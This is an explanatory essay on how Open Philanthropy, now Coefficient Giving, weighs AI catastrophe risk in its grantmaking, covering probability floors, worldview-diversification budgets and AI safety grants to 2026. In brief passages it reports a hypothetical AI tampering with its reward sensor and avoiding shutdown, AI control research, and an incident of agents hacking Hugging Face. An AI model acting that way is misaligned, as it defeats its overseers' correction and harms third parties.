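# How Open Philanthropy decides what to do about AI catastrophe risk when estimates disagree

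## The 2016 decision to fund AI risk work, and the grants that followed

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is an American grantmaking organisation and one of the largest funders of research on the dangers of artificial intelligence. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had directed more than $4 billion since its founding and had changed its name because of its growing work for other donors. It also funds malaria prevention, farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness and campaigns to build more housing.

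Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, which grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and led it for many years before leaving in April 2024. In May 2016 he published two essays on why Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority that year. The essays come closest to a founding argument for the AI programme, but they never became official doctrine. In a later reading list of its staff's work on AI, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had no "institutional view" on the subject and that its staff often disagreed.

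### Expected value and transformative AI

Karnofsky reasoned in terms of expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives. On this view, a funder can sensibly back projects that will probably fail, because the few successes may be large enough to make up for the failures. Open Philanthropy calls this policy hits-based giving.

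The case for AI work involves two easily confused probabilities: the chance that transformative AI arrives by some date, and the chance that AI causes a global disaster, or the catastrophe probability. The first can be high even if the second is low, and Karnofsky expected the consequences of AI progress to be mostly good.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves much to judgment, he added a more concrete test. AI would probably qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition, or if it could perform the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 at about the same cost as humans. AI-based surveillance or weapons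 could also qualify if they were the main driver of the transition. The test doesn't require consciousness or the full range of human abilities, so the concept is broader than "artificial general intelligence" and could be realized in more ways.

### Where the 10% came from

Karnofsky thought there was a "nontrivial likelihood" of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036). He defined this as "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". By this he meant he was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would put the probability at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would put it at 1% or more.

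Surveys and trends gave Karnofsky little to rely on. The survey he thought most useful, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, asked AI researchers for the year by which they saw a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but he suspected that most people had answered without much thought. Estimates of when affordable computers would match the processing power of a brain suggested that they might already have done so, but he thought this had very limited bearing on what AI systems would be able to do.

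Karnofsky put more weight on long conversations with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all close friends of his. They and three colleagues from outside the circle drew up a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI systems could not. The main question was whether each human skill would need its own algorithm or whether a few general methods would cover most of them. Deep learning, the technique behind recent gains in image recognition, speech recognition and the game of Go, was some evidence for general methods. The list was not clearly long, many of its problems looked as if they might share solutions, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Together, the group's subjective views suggested a chance of 10% or more. Karnofsky conceded that outsiders could not check any of this, since he could not share the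 list and had not documented the conversations.

He also had to answer his own earlier criticism of reasoning that resembles "Pascal's Mugging", in which someone demands action on a tiny and groundless probability because the stakes are enormous. AI risk had been one of his targets. He replied in 2016 that the investigation could have produced a lower number but did not. The number would have been lower if the list of open problems had been longer or more varied, or if the advisers had been more doubtful. He also thought a person could tell a 10% chance from smaller ones. For comparison, he gave no more than a 5% chance to meat grown from stem cells becoming competitive with ordinary meat over the same 20 years. This refutes the charge that the number was arbitrary, but it does less to answer the worry that the advisers all erred in the same direction, because the number and the test of it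 came from the same few people.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Karnofsky's companion essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, assessed AI against the three criteria Open Philanthropy used to choose causes.

He first considered the importance of the risk, which he based on two dangers. Authoritarians or terrorists might misuse a very powerful technology, or a capable system might cause an accident by pursuing the goal its programmers had specified rather than the one they intended. His example was a system trained to maximise a reward signal. If it became good enough at learning, it could tamper with the sensor that reports the reward to make it always show the maximum, and then avoid being shut down. Such behaviour might appear only after deployment, even if the system had looked safe in every test. He gave less attention to job losses and inequality,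 which he expected to develop gradually and do less extreme damage.

He gave no figure for the probability of a catastrophic accident. His "rough impression" was that it was not high overall, once he allowed for the precautions people would take, but that it might be high enough to matter a great deal given the stakes. He had encountered very large differences of opinion on this and could imagine changing his mind within a year or two.

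The step from there to a funding priority is a multiplication. Karnofsky did not write it out, but it has roughly this form:

*expected benefit = P(transformative AI within 20 years) × P(catastrophe, if it arrives) × share of that danger the grants remove × harm of the catastrophe*

Karnofsky put a number only on the first factor, a "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years." That cuts the value of AI work to a tenth. Open Philanthropy's best hopes in US policy were for reforms worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but he judged that the stakes of AI, which included permanent damage to the whole world, were more than large enough to make up for the low probability. As an invented example, if AI of this kind has a 10% chance of arriving and a 5% chance of causing extinction if it arrives, and grants remove one hundredth of that danger, they reduce the chance of extinction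 by one in 20,000. Across the 7.4 billion people alive in 2016, that is 370,000 expected lives saved. With a 1% chance of arrival, it falls to 37,000. Dividing either of the other two numbers by ten would have the same effect, so the result depends just as much on the factors Karnofsky did not estimate.

He said that if he had thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible, he would still have made AI risk a focus area, but with a lower priority. His 10% estimate determined the cause's priority and how much senior staff time it received. Staff time was the main commitment in 2016, since he did not expect to find many large grants to make at first.

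Open Philanthropy could judge that AI risk was neglected without relying on a forecast. Only a few organisations worked on the risks, and they had little contact with mainstream AI researchers. Most were tied to the effective altruism community, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Karnofsky knew of only one comparably large private funder, Elon Musk, who had turned his attention to OpenAI, a new laboratory.

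Tractability had long been his main doubt. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and he used to think its methods would differ so much from current ones that early technical work would be wasted. He became less doubtful for two reasons. First, the technology might arrive within 20 years, and in that case today's methods were more likely to be relevant. Second, he had come to believe that some technical problems were worth working on whenever it arrived, such as making systems robust to unfamiliar inputs or making their workings easier to understand. The first reason relies on the same 10% estimate as before, so an error in that estimate would weaken the case on two of the three criteria.

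### The trouble with publishing a lower bound

Karnofsky's "at least 10%" is consistent with a private estimate of 12% or 50%. A reader who sees only this minimum will tend to remember it as his forecast, and Karnofsky made that mistake easier by writing of a 10% discount in his comparison with US policy. The survey he cited suggests that the middle of the range was higher, since its median respondent put the chance at 10% by 2024, twelve years before his window closed. Anyone who used his figure to set a budget or choose a career was relying on a number he had picked because he didn't expect the true one to be lower.

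Giving a floor still had advantages. To decide whether AI belonged among the priorities, Karnofsky needed to know only whether the chance cleared a threshold, and if 10% cleared it, so would 40%. His evidence consisted of private conversations, so a central estimate of, say, 25% would have suggested a precision he did not have. Giving two floors also showed how far he thought the figure might fall under scrutiny, which he could not have shown with a single number.

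This defence works for the decision to enter the field, but not for any choice that a higher number would reverse. Patient support for young researchers suits a 10% chance spread over 20 years. If the chance were 60%, with much of it in the first decade, a funder ought to spend sooner, and on people who could already do the work. A minimum estimate doesn't help a funder choose between these plans, and Karnofsky did not give even a minimum for the probability of catastrophe.

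### Working without a forecast

He responded in 2016 by choosing grants that relied as little as possible on prediction. He preferred work that would be useful in many scenarios, and most of all he wanted more people with strong technical backgrounds thinking about the risks. The field would then have grown even if the first projects failed. Open Philanthropy already worked this way on immigration and macroeconomic policy, where it supported institutions for years without expecting quick results.

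Open Philanthropy also requested conversations with 35 AI researchers it did not know well, making a particular effort to reach sceptics, and held 25. About three-quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. Karnofsky met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, and the talks slightly raised his opinion of the cause. However, most of the researchers had not thought much about the question, so their mild agreement is weak support. A few prominent people he suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk, so he probably missed some of the best objections.

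Karnofsky also worried about doing harm. He thought talk of AI disasters had already produced exaggerated press coverage, and that more of it could bring on premature regulation, which might slow useful research or drive it abroad. Researchers who opposed such regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of risk. He therefore wanted technical experts to assess technical grants, and the funder to take a lot of advice and reflect before committing to large grants.

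His published reservations included the fear of an "echo chamber", in which his closest advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced one another's belief that the cause mattered, though he did not think this was a decisive objection. He also acknowledged that AI laboratories might do all the necessary safety work themselves, and that catastrophic accidents might be fairly easy to prevent, in which case the early grants would look like a poor use of money. He considered these risks worth taking and promised a formal review in about a year.

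### The grants from 2017 to 2026

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which would give it a voice in how a leading laboratory handled safety, and less from what the money would buy. That voice would be very valuable if the laboratory's systems could cause a catastrophe and of little value otherwise, so the case for the grant depended mainly on the risk being high. But if the risk was high, the grant could also do harm by helping the laboratory build dangerous systems sooner. The echo chamber concern applies here too, because Amodei, one of the three advisers behind the 10% estimate, was by then working at OpenAI, a tie Open Philanthropy disclosed.

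A much smaller grant came closer to the 2016 plan. Alexander Berger, now chief executive, recalled in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the funder gave $250,000 in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and by its own count more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The grant is a clear success as hits-based giving. Whether it also benefited the world depends on how large the risk from AI is, because if the risk is small, several hundred able people might have done more good elsewhere.

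By early 2025 better models had made safety experiments easier, and money and talent had become the main bottlenecks. The funder's technical safety team published a request for proposals on priority research directions. Coefficient Giving credited the request with helping the team make more than 200 grants in 2025, worth $157 million, up from $46 million the year before. Safety research that makes models more reliable or easier to understand also improves ordinary products, so it is useful even if catastrophe was never likely, unlike research on failures that would appear only in far more capable systems.

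The largest sums are more recent. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Berger had warned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. Growth in AI funding has not displaced the older causes, because the funder divides its money among competing views of how to do good. Reid reported in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026) that the 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations was $1 billion, about the same as the figure for AI.

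Three of the 2026 grants depend on the size of the risk to quite different degrees:

- Resolution, a new organisation under the researcher Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million, the funder's largest AI safety grant. It works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The researchers hope to find methods that give higher confidence in alignment, or else evidence of why it is hard, so the work could itself change estimates of the risk. If the risk is low, most of what the money buys is reassurance.
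- Redwood Research received more than $70 million over two years. It studies AI control, meaning safeguards that hold even when a model tries to get around them. The value of this rises with the chance that models act against their developers, but part of it no longer waits on a forecast. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking the AI company Hugging Face. Protection against that sort of thing is useful in a low-risk world as well.
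- Epoch AI received $68 million over three years to collect public data on the progress of AI and its economic effects. This pays off at any level of risk. Data that showed progress stalling would be as useful to a funder setting its budget as data that showed it speeding up.

The funder's procedures have changed along with the amounts. In 2016 Karnofsky prescribed slow consultation. Now a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The funder took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It knows the field far better than it did in 2016, and delay does more harm if transformative AI is close. But quick approval leaves less time to hear from sceptics, and if transformative AI is not close, the funder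 will have given up some of its protection against bad grants without gaining anything.

### How the funder describes the risk in 2026

Coefficient Giving still describes the danger in words rather than numbers. The page for its AI fund, *Navigating Transformative AI*, lists "serious risks from misuse, accidents, loss of control, and other problems". In its call for proposals on AI governance, it wrote that rapid progress could "plausibly" lead to extreme risks, including human extinction or permanent disempowerment by misaligned AI, and that scientists still debate the nature and extent of these risks. "Plausibly" is a weaker claim than Karnofsky's floor, and it would fit a catastrophe probability of 2% or of 40%.

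The funder's staff have become much more definite about timing. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of new safety organisations, opens by stating that "the world is not ready for transformative AI". George Rosenfeld, the deputy director for catastrophic risks, told family and friends in *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (2026) that AI could transform the world in the coming years and that the current trajectory worried him. Berger, who had at first doubted that AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed, wrote in March that people who expected powerful AI soon had predicted events much better than he had. A team under Claire Zabel now plans for powerful AI to arrive within a few years, while the other AI teams spread their work across different possible dates.

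In the September update, Coefficient Giving said that most of its AI work is worth doing "even under long timelines". This claim is about when transformative AI will arrive. A grant that is worth making even if the technology arrives late can still be wasted if the technology turns out to be easy to make safe.

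## Dividing money between worldviews, from 2016 to the present

The essays of May 2016 made AI risk a priority for Open Philanthropy but did not settle how much money it should get. That depended on what else the money could fund, including malaria nets, policy reform and campaigns to free hens from cages. In December, Karnofsky explained in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) why the funder would not give all its money to the most promising of these options.

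Karnofsky used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. People with different worldviews may disagree about facts, such as whether anyone can predictably influence the distant future, or about morals, such as how much a chicken's suffering counts compared with a human's. He also included disagreement about method, because someone who has put a probability on every answer can still doubt that multiplying such poorly grounded numbers is a sound way to decide. AI risk involves all three kinds of disagreement, so two donors who agreed on the probability of catastrophe could still disagree about the value of people not yet born.

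### The case for backing the best guess

Karnofsky began with the argument against his own policy of dividing money between worldviews. GiveWell estimated that its top charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at companies spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar, which he converted into one year of hen life for every cent. If a hen's year matters as much as a human's, the campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If a human's year matters 100 times as much, the campaigns are still 100 times better, and if hens do not matter morally, the campaigns do no good. Very few sets of values make the two options equally good. So it seems that a donor who wants to do the most good in expectation should fund only the best worldview. A worldview that looked 10,000 times better than the rest would be the best choice even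 if it had only a 1% chance of being right.

Karnofsky's case for spreading money across worldviews depends on the funder finding several of them highly plausible and on returns diminishing strongly within each. He guessed that a field such as farm animal welfare or AI risk could make good use of tens of millions of dollars a year over the following decade, but that beyond that, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. Cash transfers to poor people were an exception, since he saw little sign of diminishing returns there. Investors also diversify to avoid ruin, but he thought a philanthropist had less reason to, since doing no good carries no special penalty comparable to bankruptcy.

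To keep the first condition, Karnofsky had to resist a well-known argument about the far future. Some people think the far future is the best focus even if the case for it is more than 99% likely to be misguided, because the payoff would be so large if the case were sound. Karnofsky replied that such people had in effect left themselves no realistic chance of changing their minds. He also had doubts about the expected-value method itself, and all things considered he saw the plausible worldviews as "in the same ballpark of expected value".

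Karnofsky admitted that he found this kind of uncertainty hard to model. It is a judgment rather than a result, but his argument depends on it. He wrote that the expected-value case works only for worldviews with reasonably similar expected value, and that opportunities orders of magnitude better than the rest would probably outweigh diminishing returns. Anyone persuaded by the 99% argument already rejects the premise that the worldviews are similar in expected value.

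Karnofsky described a hypothetical agreement for readers who doubt that different values can be compared at all. People with different values who do not yet know which of them will become rich might agree that whoever does should fund everyone's favourite causes up to the point of diminishing returns. On Karnofsky's curve, the rich party would lose about half the good it could have done by its own standards, and the others would gain far more than that.

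He also saw practical benefits. Staff trained in many fields would let the funder change direction if its views changed. Ten long shots should also produce a success or two, which would give some evidence about the funder's judgment. A funder wholly committed to AI risk might never find out whether its grants had any effect.

### Ten worldviews and ten units of money

A footnote in Open Philanthropy's copy of the post gives an example with ten worldviews. One unit of money does 5 units of good in the best worldview and 1 unit in each of the other nine. Putting ten times as much money into a single worldview does twice as much good. Putting all ten units into the best worldview therefore does 2 × 5 = 10 units of good, while giving one unit to each does 5 + 9 = 14, or 40% more.

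Giving more to the best worldview does more good than an even spread, according to this reference's own extension of the calculation. If ten times the money always does twice the good, then good is proportional to money raised to the power 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2. The total is highest when the last dollar given to each worldview does the same amount of good, which happens when the best worldview gets ten times as much as each of the others, or 10/19 of the money.

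| Division of the ten units | Good from the best worldview | Good from the other nine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the best | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| One unit to each | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 10/19 to the best, 1/19 to each of the others | 8.24 | 7.42 | 15.66 |

Most of the gain comes from spreading the money at all, and relatively little from getting the proportions right, which helps a funder that is unsure of its estimates. But the best option's ideal share depends on how much better it is than the others. If it is 20 times as good as each of them, it should get about 89% of the money, and if it is 100 times as good, about 99%.

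The share of money that should go to AI work could depend heavily on the size of the risk. Suppose that the value of AI work rises in proportion to the probability of catastrophe, and that at 1% it is exactly as good as each of nine alternatives. AI work should then get 10% of the money if the true probability is 1%, and 89% if it is 20%.

Karnofsky thought hidden errors strengthened the case for spreading money across worldviews. In a variant of the example, one unknown worldview is really worth 1,000 and another is worth nothing. The even spread then yields at least 1,008, and the concentrated bet yields about 208 on average. Each worldview has a 10% chance of being the one worth 1,000, which adds 100 to its expected value. The leading worldview's fivefold advantage therefore shrinks to roughly 104 against 101, so diminishing returns decide the matter. The result depends on every worldview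 having the same chance of being worth 1,000. If most of the chance of enormous value lay with one of them, the same reasoning would favour concentration.

### Buckets and the 2018 plan

Thirteen months later, in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) turned the idea into a tentative budgeting scheme. He named three main worldviews. Under the long-termist worldview, a grant's value depends on how much it improves civilisation's chances of a good long-run future. Under the near-termist, human-centric worldview, it depends on how much the grant improves human lives over a shorter period, perhaps 50 years. The near-termist, animal-inclusive worldview covers the same period, but most relevant fish, birds and mammals have at least 1% of a human's moral weight.

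Karnofsky showed that if a funder measures every grant in one unit and funds whatever scores highest, the choice of unit can decide the answer. For example, someone might think it equally likely that a chicken's interests count 1% as much as a human's and that they count for nothing. Measured in human lives, a chicken is then worth 0.5% of a person on average, so helping 300,000 chickens beats helping 1,000 people. Measured in chicken lives, a human is worth 100 chickens on one view and an astronomical number on the other, so the average is astronomical and helping the people scores higher, even though the beliefs are the same.

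Using a common unit also assumes that speculative calculations can be trusted, which some people dispute. A near-termist may reject long-termism precisely because it draws radical conclusions from guesses about the distant future. An expected-value calculation treats that distrust as a probability that long-termism is wrong, then multiplies the remaining probability by the value of an enormous future, and the result favors long-termism anyway.

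Karnofsky therefore proposed dividing the funder's capital into buckets and spending each by the standards of one worldview. A grant from the long-termist bucket would have to do more good, by those standards, than the last dollar that bucket expected to spend, and it would no longer compete directly with bed nets.

The size of a bucket would depend partly on the total value at stake and partly on credence, roughly the probability that the funder would endorse the worldview after long reflection. Suppose worldview A has 80% credence and worldview B has 20%, but B's opportunities would be 1,000 times as good if B were correct. Allocating by expected value alone would favour B by 200 to 0.8, while allocating by credence would give B only a fifth of the money. Karnofsky expected to compromise between the two methods, so high stakes would enlarge a bucket without giving it all the money.

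He also wanted to protect outlier opportunities, which do an unusual amount of good by one worldview's standards while giving up only a modest amount by another's. In his example, $1 million could buy 2 million years of improved human life, about 1,000 times the usual return on the best human-focused grants. Ordinary cage-free campaigns would still do more than twice as much good by a common measure that valued a chicken at 0.5% of a human. He thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding the human project anyway.

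Open Philanthropy gave provisional figures for the plan. Long-termist buckets would probably get at least 50% of all available capital. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. Policy work and scientific research would each get at least $50 million a year. The funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision.

Karnofsky defended the long-termist share by pointing to the size of the possible future, the neglect of catastrophic risks and his belief that transformative AI made this an unusually important period. He defended the straightforward charity share without estimating any risk, on the grounds that he and the other board members felt uneasy about giving almost nothing to plainly good causes. He thought less than 1% would be clearly too little and more than half clearly too much. Open Philanthropy would give half of the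 10% steadily each year and the other half whenever it would do the most good, which led to a $75 million grant to GiveWell's top charities for 2017.

### A deal that depends on the size of the risk

Part of the 2018 plan tied budgets to the estimated risk of permanent civilisational collapse, including extinction, over the next 100 years. Karnofsky imagined the worldviews as agents who could make agreements, with the long-termist and near-termist agents agreeing on two thresholds for this risk. If the risk seemed to rise above X%, the long-termist buckets would get more than their original share. If it seemed to fall below Y%, the near-termist buckets would get more and the long-termist buckets less.

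Both sides can gain from such a deal because they value money differently in different circumstances. As an invented example, suppose a dangerous world and a safe one are equally likely, and a long-termist dollar does four times as much good in the dangerous one. The near-termists promise $10 million in the dangerous world in return for $12 million in the safe one, so they gain $1 million on average. The long-termists give up $12 million in the safe world and receive $10 million in the dangerous one, where it does as much good as $40 million would in the safe world.

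If one group of forecasters puts the risk at 1% and another at 20%, the thresholds determine whether their disagreement affects the budget. With Y at 2% and X at 10%, the lower estimate would shift money away from the long-termist side and the higher one would shift money toward it. With X at 0.5%, both estimates would trigger the larger long-termist budget. With Y at 0.5% and X at 30%, both would leave the original shares in place. Karnofsky gave no value for either threshold, so nobody can work out from the published plan what a better estimate would be worth. The deal also covers collapse from any cause, so an estimate for AI alone would have to be combined with the risks from pandemics, war and other causes.

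In a second version of the idea, which Karnofsky called a fairness agreement, the funder would honour a deal that supporters of the different worldviews would have made before anyone had studied the risks. Long-termist work would then get more money if the danger turned out larger than one might reasonably have expected. Its share would therefore depend as much on the starting expectation as on the estimate. An estimated risk of 1% would increase the share if the starting expectation was one in 10,000, but not if it was 5%. Karnofsky thought long-termism would do well under such agreements, but he gave no starting figure.

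The idea of fairness agreements was still obscure in 2021, when a listener to an interview with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked for an explanation. The replies, which Eevee (2021) collected in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, pointed to a few paragraphs in Karnofsky's 2018 post.

### Objections to the scheme

The policy depends heavily on diminishing returns, as a simple proof shows. Suppose a donor gives a share *x* of a fixed budget to cause A and the rest to cause B, and each dollar does *a* units of good in A or *b* units in B, regardless of how much the donor has already spent. The expected total is E[*a*]*x* + E[*b*](1 − *x*). This is a straight line in *x*, so its highest point lies at one end. A Bayesian, who acts on the probability-weighted average of all the possibilities, therefore gives everything to the cause with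 the higher expected value, however uncertain *a* and *b* are.

Under a minimax rule, the donor instead chooses the division that minimizes the worst possible loss compared with what they would have done with perfect knowledge. If a dollar is worth between 0 and *A* in the first cause and between 0 and *B* in the second, and the first cause gets a share *x* of the money, the worst loss is the larger of *A*(1 − *x*) and *Bx*. This is smallest when the two are equal, at *x* = *A*/(*A* + *B*), so the donor divides the money in proportion to the most a dollar could be worth in each cause.

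The minimax rule helps Karnofsky less than it appears to. The upper limits on value are guesses, and if AI work could be 1,000 times as valuable as malaria nets, the rule assigns it 99.9% of the money. The rule's caution also serves the donor more than the people in need. A donor may prefer the certainty of helping one of two people, chosen by a coin toss, to a 60% chance of helping both, though each person would rather have a 60% chance of help than a 50% chance. Karnofsky wanted the funder to be neutral about risk, so he could not easily adopt the minimax rule. He also did not need it to spread money across worldviews. As a commenter in the discussion *The train to crazy town* observed, maximising expected value already does this when returns diminish, though it does not guarantee every worldview a substantial share.

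*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Nuño Sempere, 2023) argues against fixed budgets. Suppose a funder has one fixed annual budget for a green cause and another for a red cause. The grants it makes and turns down show how it trades one kind of good against the other. In Sempere's example, the first year's choices imply that a unit of green good is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 units of red. The next year, green opportunities are worse and red ones are better, but the budgets stay the same, so the choices imply an exchange rate inconsistent with the first year's. The funder could have achieved more of both kinds of good by moving money to green in the first year and back to red in the second.

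Defenders of the scheme can answer that several agents with different values, like voters, need not behave as if they shared one utility function. This answers the complaint about inconsistency, but such agents still have reason to want a trade that benefits them all. A better answer is that the 2018 plan allowed money in each bucket to be saved for a better year, whereas even a single worldview would waste opportunities in the same way if its annual budget were rigid. Karnofsky also wanted fairly stable budgets so that specialist staff could plan, which meant missing some trades.

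Sempere acknowledged that trading between worldviews could fix the flaw, but he thought a funder would do better to estimate the relative value of its causes directly. He estimated that the necessary research would cost less than $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions. He also conceded that such estimates were very rudimentary for speculative long-termist work, which includes work on AI risk.

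Trade between worldviews is risky if the people managing each bucket judge how much money it needs. Suppose those managing the AI bucket grow more worried every year and keep borrowing from the animal bucket, promising to repay when their worry subsides. If their worry is mistaken, they may never repay, and separate buckets were supposed to protect the animals from that mistake. One remedy is for the borrowers to state in advance which observable events would make them more or less worried.

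The philosopher Richard Y Chappell supports diversification but doubts the list of worldviews. In *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking* (2024), he argued that the usual long-termist, animal-inclusive and human-only categories do not justify large grants to conventional global health charities. The 2018 plan gives some support to this criticism, because Karnofsky thought the main worldviews might leave only trivial sums for straightforward charity and added a separate bucket to prevent that.

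### The split in 2025 and 2026

The funder still divides its money between worldviews, but by a looser method. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, an explainer that Klemin announced in the organisation's newsletter in late 2025, lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive one. The funder now thinks the strongest argument for diversifying is that some values share no common scale. It generally allocates money by how credible it finds each worldview overall, and says it has no precise formula. The explainer omits the 2018 percentages and the deal with X and Y. Under this method, a higher catastrophe probability does not enlarge the AI budget in proportion, because it affects the budget only by making the catastrophic risk worldview as a whole more convincing.

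In practice the funder also compares returns. Berger wrote in March 2026 that Coefficient Giving had historically tried to equalise the value of the last dollar "within and sometimes across cause areas", and that it still faced some zero-sum choices between worldviews. Of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025, over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. The $351 million for AI safety and the $65 million that Coefficient Giving reported for biosecurity made up about two-fifths of the total. This is consistent with the 2018 expectation that at least 50% would go to long-termist work, because that expectation covered all the capital the funder would ever spend, not a single year.

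By 2026 there was much more money to divide. Coefficient Giving reported that Good Ventures' available assets had risen about 50% since the end of 2023, and the funder set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations. In July it raised this to $1 billion. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that the new sum is more than twice the $418 million GiveWell committed from all its donors in 2025. AI safety funding was on track for a similar amount, and biosecurity funding had passed $150 million by September.

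Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to the prospect of more money later from Good Ventures and other donors. If others will soon fund the best health programmes, it makes sense to fund those programmes sooner and help them grow. The forecast is uncertain, and Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) considers the new money as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero. In both July and September, the funder described the increase as a one-off surge.

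Open Philanthropy chose GiveWell more because of a comparison within one worldview than because of a bargain between several. It lowered its standard for global health grants from 2,000 times the value of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year to 1,000 times. It estimated that the new standard equalled about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale, where GiveWell's standard had just fallen from 8 to 6. GiveWell's last dollar therefore still did more good than Open Philanthropy's, so moving money to GiveWell was an improvement. Berger also valued the grants for adding modest diversification, because they are safer and have better evidence behind them than Open Philanthropy's policy and research bets. Otis Reid, who leads the global health work, thought the comparison of standards already accounted for that benefit.

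Beliefs about AI also affected the health budget. Open Philanthropy expects that transformative AI, if the world handles it safely, could make everyone much richer and reduce the need for health aid. If such AI is more likely to arrive soon, there is more reason to spend a fixed health budget faster. This reasoning depends on the probability that transformative AI arrives, and the probability of catastrophe matters only because the benefit requires a good outcome.

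The probability of catastrophe could matter a great deal if Open Philanthropy judged AI grants by the standard it now uses for health work, a year of healthy life for $100. Karnofsky suggested in 2018 that some work on catastrophic risks might pass a near-termist test based on its benefits to people alive today. As an invented example, suppose $1 billion in grants removes one thousandth of the risk that AI kills all 8 billion people, each with 40 healthy years left. If the risk is 20%, the grants save a year of healthy life for about $16 and pass easily, but if it is 1%, they save one for about $310 and fail. A long-termist who counts vast future generations would probably fund the grants in both cases, so in this example an accurate estimate is more useful to the near-termist.

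Dalva, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized the size of the GiveWell commitment, arguing that AI, biosecurity and several other causes would bring higher returns over ten years. Dalva became much less opposed on hearing that budgets were rising in every category. Another participant said that the funder now features only selected grants on its website. Someone in the same thread asked whether it publishes how it divides money between worldviews, but no one answered.

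## The Most Important Century series and the argument from modest probabilities

The 2018 plan gave at least half of Open Philanthropy's capital to long-termist work, partly because Karnofsky believed transformative AI made this an unusually important period. But he had nothing to show sceptics who asked why. In an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he said Open Philanthropy was committing large amounts of money and talent on the basis of informal conversations, whiteboard sketches and circulating documents. Outsiders could not inspect or criticise this reasoning, which he thought was unhealthy.

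Open Philanthropy's first remedy was a research team, Worldview Investigations, which wrote long technical reports on the main assumptions. The reports were dense, and none explained how the assumptions fitted together. In 2021 Karnofsky set out the whole argument for general readers in a series on his blog, Cold Takes. He argued that this could be the most important century in human history, because advanced AI could speed up science so much that a future most people think of as remote would arrive within decades.

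### The argument of the series

Karnofsky began his summary, *The "most important century" blog post series*, with the distant future. He used "digital people" to show how much control technology might give people over their surroundings. These would be conscious beings made of software and living in virtual environments. Someone could copy them, run them at different speeds or reset them. They would not have to fall ill or be poor, but whoever ran their environment could hold absolute power over them. Such a civilisation could spread through the galaxy and last a very long time, so the values it started with would matter a great deal.

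Karnofsky offered readers who doubt that software could be conscious a thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers. A person's neurons are replaced one at a time with digital devices that send exactly the same signals, until no neurons are left. The person would notice no change at any step. Digital people were only an example, and the rest of the argument does not depend on them.

Karnofsky next argued that this future could come sooner. For most of history, he said, extra resources fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas produced more resources. His illustration starts with eight ideas and eight units of food, and each idea raises the food supply by half. The supply grows to 8 × 1.5⁸, or about 205 units, enough to feed 205 people, who have 205 ideas. The loop broke a couple of centuries ago, when greater wealth stopped leading to larger populations.

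The loop makes growth speed up over time. If the number of thinkers is fixed, output *Y* grows at a steady percentage rate, so d*Y*/d*t* = *cY*. If the number of thinkers rises with output, the percentage rate rises too, and d*Y*/d*t* = *kY*². The solution is *Y* = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1/(*kY*₀). In practice, growth would accelerate until it hit some limit outside the model. Karnofsky wrote that standard growth models imply such an "economic singularity" if a technology fully automates innovation.

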